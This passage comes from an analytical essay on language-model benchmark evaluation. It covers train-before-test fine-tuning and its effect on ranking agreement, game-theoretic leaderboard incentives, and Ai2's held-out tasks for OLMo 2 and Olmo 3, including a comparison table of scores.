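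The case is weaker for GSM8K than for MMLU, because fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches some mathematics as well as the form of the test. If two models score the same afterwards, one may have been better at mathematics before the fine-tuning erased the difference. That difference would matter to someone who wants to use a model without further training.

### Training every model before the test

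If evaluators cannot prevent models from being trained for a benchmark, they can give every model the same amount of that training. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied this idea in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* to 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, for five passes through the data at each of three learning rates. For each model and benchmark, they kept the version that did best on a separate validation set, then tested the resulting 1,464 models on their corresponding benchmarks.

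The researchers measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 without tuning to 0.76 with it, and τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ranked 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before tuning and 12% after it. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

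Part of this improvement may come from a weak starting point, since the untuned models got no solved examples in their prompts, which puts base models at a disadvantage. Adding the five examples used in OLMES might have removed some of the disagreement with much less compute. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks where tuning behaved strangely, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, so their results describe tasks on which the method works reasonably well.

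Agreement also doesn't prove that the new rankings are more accurate. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and ranking them by size alone would also produce perfect agreement. After tuning, a single underlying factor accounts for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and this factor rises with pretraining computation. Tuning may have removed differences in how much the models had practised, as Zhang and colleagues believe, but it may also have hidden real differences in what they had learned.

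They offer one good reason to think that tuning doesn't create the rankings. Before tuning, they ranked the models by how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and other sources published after all the models were released. For base models, this ranking agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after tuning (τ of 0.78), but for instruction-tuned models the agreement was only 0.51. A developer comparing base models could therefore get much of the same information from a simple text-prediction test, without tuning them.

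The full procedure takes a lot of compute, with about 4,400 tuning runs for this study. Many benchmarks also have no training questions, and some companies don't easily allow others to fine-tune their models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) may solve the problem of missing training questions. It prepares models with reinforcement learning instead and reports a similar rise in agreement between two mathematics benchmarks without using their training data.

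Tuning every model could also change how developers behave. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a benchmark as a game in which developers decide how much to train for the test. With current benchmarks, the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever the developers choose, at least one could do better by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. If the evaluator tunes every model first, there is exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality. This result assumes that each model has an underlying quality that can be ranked.

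Zhang and colleagues propose using the method alongside ordinary tests. It estimates what a model could do after adaptation, so it suits a team choosing a base model to train further. A team that wants to use a model as it is needs the untuned score.

### Tasks kept out of development

Ai2 uses a check that takes fewer resources to guard against fitting a model to its own test suite. For OLMo 2, it set aside AGIEval (questions from human exams), MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA and most of GSM8K, and did not run the finished models on them before release. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter model with its predecessor and a competing Meta model.

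| Test | OLMo-7B-0424 | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six development tasks | 59.1 | 67.0 | 65.8 |
| AGIEval, held out | 43.9 | 50.4 | 51.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, held out | 22.1 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| TriviaQA, held out | 58.8 | 78.0 | 80.3 |
| GSM8K, mostly held out | 27.7 | 67.5 | 56.5 |

OLMo 2 improved on its predecessor on every benchmark, which supports Ai2's conclusion that the gains largely carried over. GSM8K is poor evidence for that conclusion, however. When the developers saw weak mathematics results after pretraining, they used 200 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions to guide their choice of new data. That data included the GSM8K training questions and billions of tokens of synthetic mathematics, so the model had already trained on the same kind of question as the 1,119 it hadn't seen.

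The comparison with Llama is less favourable. OLMo 2 leads by about 1 point on the development tasks but trails by an average of 2.3 points on the three tasks that Ai2 held out completely. Relative to each of the other four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in Ai2's results, OLMo 2 also does 1 to 6 points worse on those three tasks than on the development tasks. We would expect this if a model's scores on the tasks used to develop it overstate its ability. However, three tasks are a small sample, and the other models' developers may have used some of them during their own work.

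Olmo 3 shows a similar pattern in mathematics. The 32-billion-parameter model scores 61.9 on the development tasks, nearly equal to Llama 3.1 70B's 62.0, but only 29.6 on the held-out DeepMind Mathematics, where Llama scores 40.3. It still beats OLMo 2 32B by 7.6 points on the held-out test, close to its 8.0-point lead on the development tasks. The held-out results therefore support the claim that Ai2's models improved, but cast some doubt on the comparison with other developers' models.

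Held-out tasks offer less protection against training on a test format. Tülu 3's unseen tasks changed the prompt style as well as the questions, but AGIEval and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests like MMLU, so a model trained to choose answer letters can benefit on all three. Held-out tasks also become less independent with reuse. MMLU-Pro was held out for both OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, and the Olmo 3 team could see OLMo 2's score on it before they began.
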